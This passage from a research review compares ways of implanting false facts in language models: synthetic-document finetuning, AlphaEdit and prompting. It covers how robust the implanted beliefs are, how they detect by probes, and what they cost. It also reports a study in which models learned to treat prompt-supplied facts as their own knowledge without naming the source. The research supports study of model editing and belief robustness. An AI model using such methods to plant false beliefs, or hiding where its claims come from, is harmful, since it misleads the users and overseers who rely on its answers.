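|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | High, except for egregious facts | Often gives up the false fact | Mostly classes the false fact as true |
| AlphaEdit | Low | Low | Low |
| Synthetic documents | High, except for egregious facts | Mostly keeps the false fact, less so for egregious ones | Mostly classes the false fact as true |

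AlphaEdit may have performed poorly partly because of the material. The method links a subject to a short answer, and Slocum and colleagues found it hard to reduce a detailed story to such links without losing the context that connects its parts. Making more edits for each claim did not consistently help.

The model's beliefs from synthetic documents also persisted through longer reasoning. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions with other facts it knew. The extra reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In the MQuAKE experiment, by contrast, reasoning often brought back the old belief. That experiment trained the model on a few dozen questions for each fact, while the synthetic documents supplied supporting details that the model could cite to defend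 the fact.

Varied documents seem to be a major reason the method works. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, using more kinds of documents barely changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on related tasks. This agrees with the twenty-fact experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, in which varied examples helped a model use what it had learned.

### Beliefs that hold in one test and fail in another

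The egregious facts show most clearly that a model can apply a belief in many contexts and still contradict it in others. After training on an inverse-cube law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the same model to critique a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

The model's prior beliefs predict much of this brittleness. The probability the model gave to a false fact before training explained nearly 60% of the variation in most of the scores afterwards. A developer could therefore estimate in advance which updates will need the most work.

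The easiest class, events after the knowledge cutoff, is weak evidence about how models handle surprising news. Slocum and colleagues built it by denying real events that were themselves surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. The false versions, in which nothing happened, were easy to believe, and the untrained model often favoured them already. So although real updates are true and seldom contradict basic science, surprising ones, such as news that a government has fallen, are harder for a model to believe than the claims in this class.

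These scores also can't show how often one model contradicts itself, because each score is a separate average for one test. Slocum and colleagues found the inverse-cube case by comparing the transcripts.

### Facts that turn up where they don't belong

Training on one subject can also make a model bring it up too often. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false fact about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When they asked it what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, it gave Relyvrio as an example. Models trained on synthetic documents alone made such mentions much more often than the original model did.

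Mixing in an equal amount of web text reduced the problem. Starting each synthetic document with a short tag and leaving the tag out of the loss also helped. The model could then learn to bring up the subject after the tag without learning to write the tag. With both measures, the model still mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than it did before the training.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that training a model on a false fact also made it worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents each, with one false fact per copy. The copies' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. The documents came without added web text or tags, so the measures that Slocum and colleagues recommend might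 have prevented some of the damage.

### Many facts in one model

Slocum and colleagues put many facts into one model in only one of their main experiments. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and used another 20 facts that they did not implant. They then trained a stricter probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe still classified most of the false facts as false. It failed on all those dated after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five dated before it, which suggests that the model represented those false facts much like ordinary truths.

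The probe's success does not prove that the model disbelieved the other facts. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words that express surprise, and the probe may have detected those words. The experiment also does not show whether the facts are consistent with each other or survive later updates, because the probe tested each fact separately and the model learned all 40 together.

Sutradhar and Roger avoid retraining the model for every fact. They trained one model on documents describing up to 10,000 false facts, with each document's fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put a new fact in that part. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's answers treated the new fact as the model's own knowledge. That share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

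An answer counts as a failure in these figures if it mentions that the fact came from the prompt. The original model usually mentioned this when it answered as if a fact were true, so some of the rise comes from the model learning not to name its source. The belief also held up less well when challenged than one taught by training on documents about that fact.

This method resembles retrieval more than a weight update, because the fact has to stay in the prompt. It helps keep beliefs consistent, since a new fact changes no weights and so can't overwrite an earlier one. The method also suggests that a model can learn to accept new facts and act on them as a general skill, without separate training on the consequences of each.

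### The price of writing everything out

Without such a general skill, the number of consequences is a serious problem. If a fact has ten direct consequences, each of those has ten more, and so on, there are 1,110 within three steps. Errors also build up with each step. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will get all three steps right for only 86% of its three-step conclusions. Akyürek and colleagues stopped after one step, and they warn that their method may also reinforce a model's false beliefs.

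Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a developer doesn't need to write out every consequence of a fact. The researchers used about 25 to 55 training questions per fact, and half as many worked nearly as well. For Qwen3-32B, the method took 0.1 to 0.6 GPU-hours per fact.

Synthetic documents cost more. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, at about 500 tokens each. Generating these 20 million tokens cost about $80 with one model and $16 with a cheaper one, so a thousand facts would cost between $16,000 and $80,000 before any training. The model usually began to believe a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and for plausible facts, repeating a smaller set worked about as well. But for one egregious fact, repeating 2,000 documents rather than using 40,000 different ones lowered the belief score from 80% to 50%. Hase and colleagues' complaint about unequal computation applies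 here because AlphaEdit used far less computation, although giving it more did not close the gap.

The effect of mistakes in the generated material is harder to estimate. Gao and colleagues checked 200 of their MQuAKE questions by hand and found that four required only one step and four gave away the answer. This check doesn't show that the teacher's answers were right. Slocum and colleagues found that it made no difference whether their documents named real experts, invented ones or none. A model may therefore learn a mistaken consequence as readily as a correct one if the documents agree with each other.

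Correct consequences can also go out of date. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of documents about a company's move to London, including its new employment law and tax rules. If the company later moves to Dublin, the next update has to replace all of these beliefs, and the first update has made them harder to change. Gao and colleagues list conflicts between updates as an open problem. A useful test would be to teach a model a fact through its consequences, replace the fact, and count how many of the old consequences the model still believes.
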